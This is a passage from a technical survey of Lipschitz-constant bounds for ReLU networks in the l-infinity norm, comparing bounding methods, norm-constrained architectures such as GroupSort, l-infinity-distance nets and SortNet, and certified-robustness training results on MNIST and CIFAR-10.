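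Interval propagation uses the biases. If every bias is 1, it gives the correct bound of 0 on any box that does not contain x = −1, because the neurons there are either all on or all off. On a box that contains this point, it gives d/2. LipMIP also gives d/2 on such a box, because all the neurons have their kinks at the same point, so the network is not in general position.

The value d/2 is the true constant of a nearly identical network. If we lower the biases of the neurons with positive output weights by a tiny amount η, the slope becomes −d/2 on an interval of length η. This raises the true constant from 0 to d/2, although no output changes by more than ηd/2.

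The network built from a graph shows a similar loss that does not depend on coinciding kinks. In a graph of 100 nodes, each joined to all the others, the largest independent set has one node, so the true constant is 1. The formal constant allows all 100 detectors to be on at once. Each input then has a derivative of 1/100 through its own detector and −99/100 through the others, for a total of −98/100. The absolute values of these totals add up to 98 over the 100 inputs. No other choice of slopes gives more, so the formal constant is 98.

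These networks are built to be extreme, and the gap can be much smaller after ordinary training. On the synthetic network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, Shi and colleagues' search at ε = 0.05 stopped well before its time limit, apparently because its worst case had no undecided neurons left. If so, its result of 15.82 is the gradient norm for a pattern that no input in the box produces, since the true constant is 15.71. Ignoring which patterns can occur together then raised the result by less than 1% in that box. On the two smallest of Wang and colleagues' MNIST networks with one hidden layer, sampled gradients reached the formal constant, so there was no gap even globally. For wide and deep networks, the size of the gap remains unknown because no one can compute either constant.

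### Local bounds in the ℓ2 norm

Some current local methods, such as ECLipsE-Gen-Local, still measure the input in ℓ2. Xu and Sivaranjani found that ECLipsE-Gen-Local's bounds approach the ℓ2 norm of the gradient at the centre as the ball of inputs shrinks. If no neuron can switch within the ball, this norm is the exact ℓ2 constant. A single backward pass computes the gradient. In this case its ℓ1 norm is the exact ℓ∞ constant, so there is no reason to convert from ℓ2.

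Conversion has another drawback on larger regions, because the ℓ2 ball must contain the whole ℓ∞ box. Narrowing the range of each neuron's slope works in any norm, so the direct SDP can use intervals computed on the box. Each neuron that cannot switch within the box then drops out of the SDP's matrix.

In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use a reduction of this kind to make local SDPs feasible for networks with hundreds of neurons. They replace the network with a smaller one that computes the same function near the chosen input. They also add constraints that describe ReLU more accurately than its slope limits do. They then use the dual of their SDP to test whether the bound is exact. When the test succeeds, the bound equals the true local constant, and no search over activation patterns is needed.

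## Networks designed to have a known ℓ∞ constant

One can build a network from layers whose ℓ∞ Lipschitz constants are at most 1, rather than bounding the constant of a finished network. The whole network's constant is then also at most 1, because it cannot exceed the product of the layers' constants. Certifying an image takes one forward pass, and the certified radius is half the margin.

The constraint alone does not make a network more robust. Dividing the logits of any ReLU network by its norm product K* gives a network with constant at most 1, but the margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii stay the same. Larger certified radii require larger margins under the constraint, and how large the margins can be depends on the functions the layers can represent.

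### Ordinary layers with bounded weights

The simplest design uses ordinary layers, h ↦ σ(Wh + b), in which the absolute values in each row of W sum to at most 1 and the activation σ acts on each neuron separately with slopes between −1 and 1. Neither the affine map nor the activation can increase the largest change in any entry, so each layer has ℓ∞ constant at most 1.

These networks cannot represent every function with constant 1. K3, the sum over paths, adds up a bound on each partial derivative, and it never exceeds K*. If K* is at most 1, then

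max |∂f/∂x₁| + … + max |∂f/∂xₙ| ≤ 1,

where each maximum is over all inputs. The ℓ∞ constant adds up the partial derivatives at a single input, so it can be much smaller than this sum.

For the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the maxima sum to 3, although the ℓ∞ constant is 2. So f/2 has constant 1, but no network of this kind computes it. The best possible is f/3, which a network with absolute values as activations can compute, because

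f(x) = x₂ + |(x₁ + x₂)/2| − |(x₁ − x₂)/2|.

The weights inside each absolute value sum to 1, and the absolute values of the three output weights sum to 3. A neuron can pass x₂ on unchanged over any bounded range by computing |x₂ + C| − C, if C is large enough.

The loss grows with the number of inputs. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) study data sets in which every input value is 0 or 1, so any two different inputs are at ℓ∞ distance 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier, whose logit for each class is minus the distance to the closest example of that class, has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1 and certifies a radius of ½ on every example.

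Suppose the label is the logical AND of d bits, and the data are the all-ones input and the d inputs with a single 0. Flipping bit i changes a logit by at most the maximum of its partial derivative with respect to xᵢ. These maxima sum to at most 1 for each logit, so for some bit, the changes in the two logits add up to at most 2/d. The margins at the all-ones input and the input with that bit set to 0 therefore sum to at most 2/d, so at least one is at most 1/d. The certified radius at that input is at most 1/(2d), compared with ½ for the nearest-neighbour classifier. For d = 784, as on MNIST, this is 0.0006, or less than a fifth of one brightness step.

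Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit, 1/(2d), for every non-constant function that depends only on how many bits are 1, including OR, majority and parity. They also show that some network reaches this limit. They suggest that norm-constrained networks do badly on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white.

A related theorem concerns order statistics, which are functions that return the k-th largest of d numbers, such as the maximum or the median. They all have ℓ∞ constant 1. When a network of this kind approximates an order statistic on inputs between 0 and 1, its maximum error is at least ½ − 1/(2d). The constant function ½ has a maximum error of ½, so when d is large, a network of this kind, however large, can have only a slightly better maximum error than a constant.

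Earlier explanations attributed the limitation to the activation. A nonlinear monotonic activation such as ReLU must have a slope below 1 somewhere, which shrinks gradients as they pass through the layers. The absolute value avoids this because its slope is 1 or −1, but the theorems still cover it, along with every other activation that acts on neurons one at a time. Even with only two inputs, the error is at least ¼.

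### Saturated activations

The absolute value does help in another way, because it is saturated, meaning that its matrix of derivatives has norm exactly 1 at almost every input. ReLU is not saturated, because its slope is 0 for a neuron that is off. Kuang and Lin (2026) use saturated activations in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* and state that saturation makes the layerwise bound tight with respect to the weight matrices, but they do not measure how loose it is. The bound is not exactly tight for the absolute-value version of f above, which has a norm product of 3 and a true constant of 2. Saturation removes the looseness due to neurons that are off, but contributions from different neurons can still cancel.

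Kuang and Lin apply the bound to differential equations dx/dt = v(x) in which the ℓ∞ distance between two solutions never grows. They prove that a Lipschitz function v has this property exactly when

v(x) = −γx + φ(x)

for some number γ ≥ 0 and some function φ with ℓ∞ constant at most γ. One direction is easy to see. A short time step h maps x to (1 − hγ)x + hφ(x), and the constant of this map is at most (1 − hγ) + hγ = 1. Any network φ with a known bound therefore gives a stable system, and ordinary gradient descent can train it without further constraints.

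For matrices with d rows and columns, computing the bound takes on the order of d² operations, the same as a forward pass, while semidefinite programming takes roughly d^3.5. In a small test, a network with 40 hidden neurons and absolute values learned from 100 pairs of start and end states how opinions converge in a group of four. The choice of norm excludes some stable systems. For example, a two-dimensional linear system does not satisfy the condition if its solutions oscillate too fast compared with their decay, even with a weighted ℓ∞ norm.

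Training can also reduce the remaining looseness in the bound. Kuang and colleagues penalise the norm product during training, but their reported results are for the ℓ2 norm.

### Whether a tighter bound would be enough

The impossibility theorems apply only to networks constrained layer by layer, and Zhang and colleagues expect more careful bounding methods to avoid these limits. Whether a method does so depends on how it treats the partial derivatives.

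K4 also overestimates the constant, because it adds up a separate bound for each partial derivative, and K1 is never smaller than K4. Fast-Lip and RecurJac overestimate it too on any region large enough for each partial derivative to reach its maximum. On a small box, the maxima may all occur under one activation pattern, in which case adding them does not loosen the bound.

Methods that bound all the partial derivatives together can do better. For non-negative inputs, this ordinary network with three hidden neurons computes the larger of x₁ and x₂:

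m(x) = ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Bound on m | Value |
|---|---|
| K*, K3 | 3 |
| K1, K4 | 2 |
| Direct SDP | 1.41 |
| Exact ℓ2 constant, converted | 1.41 |
| Formal and true ℓ∞ constants | 1 |

If d is a power of two, copies of m arranged like a knockout tournament compute the largest of d inputs with log₂ d hidden layers. The formal constant is still 1, because the absolute values of m's two partial derivatives sum to at most 1 for every choice of slopes. But each partial derivative of the maximum equals 1 at some input, so K*, K3, K1 and K4 are all at least d. With 1,024 inputs, the true constant is 1, converting the exact ℓ2 constant gives 32, and the closed-form bounds are at least 1,024.

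Ordinary layers can thus represent order statistics without a large Lipschitz constant. A method that keeps ordinary layers needs a bound close to the formal constant, and the methods that compute such a bound work only on small networks. The designs below change the layers so that the simplest bound is good enough.

### Sorting activations

In 2019 Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort networks, which keep the bounded weight rows but replace the activation. Each layer computes Wh + b, divides its entries into groups and sorts each group in descending order. Sorting has ℓ∞ constant 1. If the k-th largest value is t and no entry changes by more than ε, the k largest entries are still at least t − ε, so the k-th largest value falls by at most ε. By symmetry, it rises by at most ε.

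Sorting avoids the limit on ordinary layers because the k-th largest entry depends on only one input at a time, and a different input can take that role elsewhere. Each partial derivative can reach 1 somewhere, although at any one input they sum to at most 1. Groups of two, which give the MaxMin activation, are enough to represent f/2 exactly on a bounded range. If p = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and q = (x₁ − x₂)/2, then

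f(x)/2 = min( max(p, 0), max(x₂, min(−q, 0)) ),

and every step has constant 1.

However, MaxMin networks need to be deep. Each neuron after a MaxMin step depends on two weight rows instead of one, so the limit on the sum of the maximum partial derivatives doubles with each hidden layer. With k hidden layers, Zhang and colleagues show that the error in approximating an order statistic is at least ½ − 2ᵏ⁻¹/d. Earlier work had used at most three hidden layers, for which the error with 784 inputs is at least 0.495. A depth proportional to log d is enough for order statistics, but some functions of d bits need a depth proportional to d. On binary inputs, a MaxMin network can do no more than a circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. Larger groups reduce the depth needed, but they take more computation to sort and are hard to train.

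### ℓ∞-distance neurons

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replace the whole neuron. Instead of a weighted sum followed by an activation, it computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the distance from its input to a learned point w, plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, the distances from x and y to w differ by at most ‖x − y‖∞, so the neuron has constant 1. A layer's ℓ∞ change is the largest change in any of its neurons, so the layer also has constant 1, whatever its width. The argument fails for other ℓp distances, because the changes in many neurons can then add up.

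One such neuron can compute the maximum of its inputs. If every entry of w is −c and the bias is −c, the output is max |xᵢ + c| − c, which equals the largest xᵢ as long as no input is below −c. With one hidden layer, these networks can represent every order statistic on a bounded range and every function of d bits, although the layer may need to be exponentially wide.

ℓ∞-distance nets can also copy the nearest-neighbour classifier. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) use one hidden neuron per training image, with w equal to the image. The output neuron for each class then returns minus the distance to the nearest image of that class. If images of different classes are more than 2r apart, this network certifies every training image at radius r. The largest such r is about 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10, above the usual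 test radii of 0.3 and 8/255 (0.031). The architecture therefore allows perfect certified accuracy on the training set, but the construction guarantees nothing about new images.

### Training difficulties

The distance ‖x − w‖∞ depends only on the coordinate where x and w differ most, so its gradient usually has a single nonzero entry. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained these networks directly, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in a pass through the data. They therefore trained with an ℓp distance instead, increased p from 8 to 1,000, and switched to ℓ∞ for the last few passes.

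They also had to adapt several standard techniques. Distances are never negative, so values grow from layer to layer unless their average is subtracted. Batch normalisation subtracts the average but also divides by the standard deviation, which would change the Lipschitz constant, so they kept only the subtraction. Deeper networks fitted even the training data worse than shallow ones, which they fixed by initialising the layers to pass their inputs on almost unchanged.

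When p is finite, a layer of ℓp-distance neurons with d inputs can have an ℓ∞ constant as large as d^(1/p). For the whole CIFAR-10 network, which has five hidden layers of 5,120 neurons each, this allows a constant of about 570 at p = 8. A large margin early in training may therefore certify very little once p is infinite.

Zhang and colleagues found that this undermined the hinge loss, which penalises an image until its margin exceeds a threshold. Certifying a radius of 8/255 requires a margin of 16/255, but the original training used a threshold of 80/255. Only 1.62% of the training images had margins above that threshold, so the loss mostly raised the average margin, regardless of the radius to be certified. Thresholds of 48/255 or less gave lower certified accuracy, even on the training images.

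The new loss starts with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, on logits multiplied by a learned factor so that their overall scale matters less. As p grows, the weight of this term falls to zero, leaving a hinge loss on correctly classified images. With the same architecture, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%.

### SortNet

The 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues combines both designs. In SortNet, each neuron computes

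u(x) = w · sort(σ(x + b)), with |w₁| + … + |wₙ| ≤ 1,

where each neuron has its own weights w and bias vector b. Adding b changes no differences, σ and sorting have constant 1, and the weighted sum changes by at most the largest change in any entry. The neuron therefore has constant at most 1. With σ(x) = |x| and all the weight on the largest entry, it is an ℓ∞-distance neuron. SortNet can also reproduce any GroupSort network on bounded inputs, by using large biases to keep the groups apart.

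Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow, so the practical version fixes the weights at wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρⁱ⁻¹ for some ρ between 0 and 1. If we drop each non-negative entry with probability ρ and take the maximum of those left, the result is the i-th largest entry exactly when we keep that entry and drop the i − 1 larger ones, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρⁱ⁻¹. The average of this random maximum is therefore the weighted sum, so training can use the random maximum instead of sorting.

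At test time the network uses only the ten largest entries. With ρ = 0.3, the other entries have a total weight of less than 0.00001. Leaving them out keeps the sum of the weights below 1, so the certificate is still valid.

### Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues compare the designs in the SortNet paper. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at ε, in percent:

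| Network | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupSort (MaxMin) | 97.0 / 79.0 | 97.0 / 2.0 | – | – |
| ℓ∞-distance, original training | 98.66 / 97.73 | 98.54 / 92.64 | 60.33 / 50.94 | 56.80 / 33.30 |
| ℓ∞-distance with ordinary final layers | 98.86 / 97.60 | 98.56 / 93.09 | 65.62 / 51.05 | 50.80 / 35.42 |
| ℓ∞-distance, improved training | 98.93 / 97.95 | 98.56 / 93.20 | 60.61 / 54.12 | 54.30 / 40.06 |
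| SortNet | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 65.96 / 56.67 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
| SortNet with ordinary final layers | – | – | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.13 / 39.99 |

The SortNet results on MNIST are the best of eight runs by certified accuracy, but the spread is small, with a median of 98.07% at ε = 0.1. For the networks with ordinary final layers, the certificate combines a Lipschitz bound on the main part of the network, which cannot enlarge an ℓ∞ box, with interval propagation through the last two layers.

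MaxMin networks do far worse than the others at ε = 0.3, which fits the theory that shallow MaxMin networks cannot represent the necessary functions. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, better training raised the certified accuracy of ℓ∞-distance networks by 6.8 points, while changing the architecture to SortNet added only 0.3. SortNet's advantage is clearer at 2/255, where it gained 2.6 points in certified accuracy and 5.4 in clean accuracy. When the researchers trained both designs with the SortNet procedure, SortNet's use of more than the largest entry often added over five points.

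A tighter bound could hardly improve these results for SortNet. A 100-step attack at 8/255 left 41.50% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified, so at most 1.1% of the images can be correct and stable but uncertified. At 2/255 the limit is 0.4%. The MaxMin network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 classifies 34.0% of the images correctly under attack, but only 2.0% are certified. SortNet's main weakness is its clean accuracy, which is about 55% in the 8/255 setting, whereas ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 90%.

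Certification takes little time even for large networks. SortNet's CIFAR-10 network has 25,600 hidden neurons and certifies all 10,000 test images in 8 seconds. The direct SDP took over a minute for one output of a network with 256 hidden neurons. Training SortNet takes nearly 12 hours, because it needs 3,000 passes through the data at about 14 seconds each.

Accuracy is much lower with more classes. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 64 by 64 pixel images, the best SortNet certified 9.54% of test images at radius 1/255 and had a clean accuracy of 14.79%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, ℓ∞-distance networks trained with the improved loss certified 11.04%.

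The paper also lists results for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, giving an ℓ2 certificate that holds with high probability. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the converted certificates gave a certified accuracy of 62.6%, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%, which is better than any network in the table. At 8/255, certified accuracy was 25.2%, compared with 40.39% for SortNet. On MNIST at 0.1, where the conversion requires an ℓ2 radius of √n × 0.1 = 2.8, it was about 12%, compared with 98% for SortNet.

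## What a tighter bound changes in certified accuracy

A tighter bound on a trained network increases its certified radii without changing its predictions, so we can calculate the gain in certified accuracy from the margins. Using a tighter bound during training also changes the weights, which can make the gain several times larger but can also produce a worse network.

### The rescaling rule

Suppose we have two sets of bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the logit differences, and the looser bounds are all c times the tighter ones. A certified radius is a margin divided by a bound, so loosening the bounds divides every radius by c. An image has a radius of at least ε under the looser bounds exactly when it has a radius of at least cε under the tighter ones. The predictions are the same either way, so

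certified accuracy at ε under the looser bounds = certified accuracy at cε under the tighter bounds.

If c differs between pairs of classes, the largest c gives a lower limit on the left side and the smallest c gives an upper limit. The rule does not apply to local bounds, because their looseness varies with the image and the size of the box.

On MNIST networks with one hidden layer, the converted LipSDP bound was 1.22 to 1.33 times the direct SDP bound. If the same ratio holds for logit differences, certifying at ε = 0.1 with the converted bound is as hard as certifying at ε = 0.122 to 0.133 with the direct bound.

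How much accuracy this costs depends on where the margins lie. Take three invented networks, each with a tight bound of 10 on every logit difference and each correct on 90% of the test images. At ε = 0.1 an image needs a margin of 1 under the tight bound and a margin of c under the loose one. The certified accuracies in percent are:

| Margins of the correct images | c = 1 | c = 1.25 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
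|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 5 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 4 | 68 | 62 | 45 | 0 |
| All equal to 1.2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Converting from an ℓ2 bound loosens the result by a factor of 1.25 when the gradient is Gaussian. This leaves certified accuracy unchanged in the top row of the table but reduces it to zero in the bottom row.

For real networks, published accuracies at several radii show how much certified accuracy a looser bound would lose. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives certified ℓ2 accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. One of the paper's own networks certifies 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3%, and an older design called AOL certifies 64.0%, 56.4% and 49.0%. A bound twice as loose would halve each certified radius, so at 36/255 the first network would lose 14.4 points and AOL would lose 7.6. If both bounds were three times as loose,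 AOL would have the higher accuracy at 36/255, with 49.0% compared with 43.3%.

### How networks adapt to a bound

A network trained to be certifiable at ε needs margins larger than ε times the computed bound. If that bound were c times the true constant for every network, training at ε would be the same as training with the exact constant at cε. This would shrink the weights more than robustness at ε requires and reduce clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues warn of this effect, and Fazlyab and colleagues cite it as a reason to use more accurate bounds in training.

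But the bound is looser for some networks than for others, even when they compute the same function. Rescaling one hidden neuron of the two-neuron network raised its norm product from 4 to 2,002 without changing any output. Including the bound in the training loss favours weights for which the bound is tight.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) measured this adaptation in ℓ2. Its networks, called GloRo Nets, compute the norm product and add one extra logit for "not certified". The value of this logit is the highest that any rival logit could reach, relative to the predicted one, after an input change of size ε. If the extra logit is the largest, the network outputs "not certified" instead of a class. Because the extra class is never the right answer in training, an ordinary classification loss penalises both wrong predictions and uncertified ones.

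On CIFAR-10, the norm product of an ordinarily trained network was about 10⁷, while the largest local constants found near the data averaged 96. For the GloRo network, the norm product was 15.8 and the best lower bound on the global constant was 11.0, so the norm product was at most 44% too large. On TinyImageNet, the norm product was 12.5 and the lower bound was 5.9.

Leino and colleagues also proved that a global constant need not certify fewer training points than local constants do. If a classifier has a certified radius of ε at two points of different classes, the points must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would belong to both classes. For two classes A and B, consider the function

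g(x) = ½ (distance from x to the nearest point of B − distance from x to the nearest point of A).

This function has Lipschitz constant 1 in whichever norm measures the distances, and its absolute value exceeds ε at each of these points, so a single global constant certifies them all. It is simpler than the function in their proof. Training may not find such a function, and even if it does, the computed bound may be too loose to certify it. The theorem also covers only a finite set of points and does not extend to new images.

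### Training against the direct SDP bound

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, ran an early direct test of these effects in ℓ∞. They used MNIST at ε = 0.1 and networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. For each pair of classes they computed the SDP bound that GeoLIP later generalised, along with two converted bounds. The spectral bound is

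√784 · ‖W‖₂ · ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖₂,

where W holds the first layer's weights and Vᵢ the output weights of class i. This is the ℓ2 norm product multiplied by 28. The Frobenius bound replaces ‖W‖₂ with the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which is never smaller.

Five networks were compared: one trained normally, one with a Frobenius penalty, one with a spectral penalty, one on adversarial attacks, and one to reduce the SDP bound. The SDP bound was the tightest on all five, as it must be, but it was still too loose to give a useful certificate for most of them. The network trained on attacks misclassified only 11% of the test images under attack, but its SDP certificate was far weaker than that error rate suggests.

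The network trained against the SDP bound had 4.2% error on clean images and about 16% under attack. Its certified error, the share of images that are misclassified or lack a certificate, was 35%, so its certified accuracy was 65%.

Solving an SDP at every training step would take far too long, so Raghunathan and colleagues used the dual program. For any vector c, the quantity

D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0)

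is an upper bound on the SDP's optimum. Here M is the matrix of the SDP, D is its number of rows, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all eigenvalues are negative. Gradient descent can lower this quantity by changing the weights and c together, and each step needs only the top eigenvector of each matrix. LipDiff later used a similar eigenvalue penalty. When training ended, the current c gave certificates nearly as good as those from solving the SDPs exactly, which took about ten minutes for each of the 45 pairs of classes.

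Under an actual attack, the networks trained with spectral and Frobenius penalties had error rates above 35%, the upper limit for the SDP-trained network under any attack. This favours the direct bound, but the comparison with conversion is not fair because the spectral and Frobenius penalties applied to the sum of the two layers' norms, while the SDP penalty applied to the bound for each pair of classes. A fair test would have put the converted bound for each pair into the loss.

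The paper also compares the SDP with a bound by Kolter and Wong, who use linear programs to bound the outputs in the box around each image. Kolter and Wong supplied a network of the same design trained against their own bound. The errors were:

| Network trained against | Under attack | Certified by the SDP | Certified by linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear programs | 22% | 93% | 26% |

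Each method gives a useful certificate for its own network and almost none for the other, even though both networks withstand most attacks. A bound's looseness on one network is therefore a poor predictor of how useful it will be for training another.

Tightening the certificate after training helped the SDP-trained network only a little, even with Chen and colleagues' HR-2 bound. A later relaxation, introduced in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), helped more. This tighter SDP applies to ReLU networks of any depth and gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it.

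### Training with local bounds

In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured the gain from tightening a certificate separately from the gain from training with it. They worked in the ℓ2 norm, with a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10. Their method uses intervals to find neurons whose output is constant near an image, deletes the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, and multiplies the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

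An ordinary ReLU is constant only when it is off. Huang and colleagues cap each ReLU at a learned upper limit, so a neuron can also be constant at that limit. They also add a penalty that encourages neurons to stay constant. In the trained networks, more than 45% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices could be deleted.

The baseline was BCP, an earlier training method that relies on a global Lipschitz bound. On a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, the results in percent were:

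| Bound used in training | Bound used for the certificate | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Global | 65.7 | 51.3 |
| Global | Local | 65.7 | 51.8 |
| Local | Global | 70.7 | 51.0 |
| Local | Local | 70.7 | 54.3 |

If a network is trained with the global bound, certifying it with the local bound instead raises certified accuracy by half a point. Training with the local bound raises certified accuracy by 3 points and clean accuracy by 5. The new network is no easier to certify with a global bound than the old one, so the gain comes from steepness that is allowed when training with the local bound but would have been penalised when training with the global bound.

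Training can also exploit errors in a bound. Spectral norms are computed with an iterative method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates it. With two iterations from a random start, the network reached 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy. With ten iterations, certified accuracy was 51.6%. Two iterations gave 54.3% when they started from the vectors saved in the previous pass through the data.

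Changing the activation affected certified accuracy more than changing the bound did. With the same number of layers, GloRo's certified accuracy was 49.3% with ReLU and 58.4% with MaxMin, which preserves the length of every vector. Adding local bounds to a MaxMin network gave 60.7%.

### Why the ℓ2 methods did not carry over to ℓ∞

GloRo's extra logit works in any norm, but Leino and colleagues found that multiplying the layers' norms gives a loose bound in ℓ∞. They evaluated only ℓ2 and pointed readers to methods designed for ℓ∞.

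The difference has a geometric explanation. In ℓ2, an orthogonal matrix can mix all its inputs and still preserve every vector's length. A network can therefore have many mixing layers with no slack between their weight matrices, and training can move towards such weights. In ℓ∞, the only square matrices that preserve every vector's norm are those that reorder the coordinates and flip signs. Any other square matrix with norm 1 shrinks some vectors. For example, the row (½, ½) maps (1, 1) to 1 but (1, −1) to 0.

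Ordinary layers lose much of their ability to mix inputs when they are adapted to the ℓ∞ norm product. This is consistent with the 2.0% certified accuracy of MaxMin networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3. ℓ∞-distance networks and SortNet avoid this loss by replacing the weighted sum.

LipNeXt is an ℓ2 design that has been trained with up to two billion parameters. Its layers combine orthogonal matrices, shifts of the image by one position, and absolute values on some channels, all of which have ℓ2 constant 1. Earlier designs usually built their orthogonal matrices from unconstrained parameters at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues were able to train larger networks by updating the matrices directly and correcting the small errors that build up.

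On CIFAR-10, their best network has 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 81.7% of the test images at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. It has 512 million parameters, and they added generated images to its training data. Without generated images, their best result at 108/255 was 45.9%.

Dividing these three radii by √3072 gives ℓ∞ radii of 0.65/255, 1.30/255 and 1.95/255. The largest is just below the usual ℓ∞ test radius of 2/255, where SortNet certifies 56.94%. On TinyImageNet, the ℓ2 radius of 108/255 becomes 0.97/255, where LipNeXt certifies 18.0%, while SortNet certifies 18.18% at 1/255. At these small radii, a certificate converted from a large ℓ2 network gives nearly the same certified accuracy as the best direct certificate from a global ℓ∞ constant, and the ℓ2 network has far higher clean accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours LipNeXt, because its radii are slightly smaller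 and it had extra data on CIFAR-10.

The converted certificate is probably of little use at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of about 443/255. The best network loses about 13 points of certified accuracy for every additional 36/255 of ℓ2 radius, and at that rate its certified accuracy would reach zero near 265/255.

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and a version trained for larger perturbations has 22.4% at a radius of 1. If the images are 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, even an ℓ2 radius of 1 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255.

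### Bounding the outputs instead of the slope

Most current ℓ∞ training for ReLU networks computes a lower bound on each logit difference over the box of radius ε around an image, without using a Lipschitz constant. If all these bounds are positive, the prediction is certified. The simplest way to compute these bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP), the same forward pass that local Lipschitz methods use to find undecided neurons. Linear relaxation instead bounds each undecided ReLU with straight lines, so changes in different neurons can still cancel.

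The exact minimum of a margin over the box is at least its value at the center minus ε times the local Lipschitz constant. Using the global constant, which is at least as large, gives a lower bound that is no tighter. An exact output bound therefore certifies every image that a Lipschitz bound can certify, and often more, but a relaxed output bound may certify fewer images than a Lipschitz bound.

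The classifier with logits A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows both cases. Its global constant is 2. The certified radii are:

| Input | Margin | Exact global constant | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Nearest tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (−2, 0), with 1 added to A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At (1, 0.3), interval bounds lose the same factor of 2 as separate Lipschitz bounds on the two logits. At (−2, 0), the output bounds take into account that the margin stays constant while both neurons are off. The global constant assumes that the margin falls at the steepest rate from the start, and even the best local constant certifies a radius of only 1.

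A network trained with output bounds can therefore be steep far from the training images, and it can rely on inactive neurons. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, found that certified models have sparser activations than other models, which fits this account.

### Current results on CIFAR-10

Training with intervals alone makes a network easy to certify but lowers its clean accuracy. The best recent methods mix an interval loss with a loss on attacked images. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

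(1 − α) · loss on an attacked image + α · interval loss,

with α between 0 and 1. The mixture is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This does not endanger the final certificate, because a separate verifier checks the trained network. The verifiers combine linear relaxation with branch and bound.

Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, a network of the same design that was trained only against attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which trains the new network to match the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image.

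Each entry below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent:

| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| SortNet, best version | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 |

At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 8 points more than SortNet and has much higher clean accuracy. At 8/255, SortNet certifies 4.6 points more than AD-CERT, using only a global Lipschitz constant. A better verifier could not close that gap, because the AD-CERT network classifies only 36.69% of the images correctly under attack. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

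The smaller differences in the table mean little. Over six runs, CC-Dist averaged 64.43% at 2/255 and 35.05% at 8/255, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.24 and ±0.50. In AD-CERT's training set-up, CC-Dist certified only 59.80% at 2/255. *CTBENCH* found that the reported advantages of newer methods shrink considerably when the older ones are tuned as carefully.

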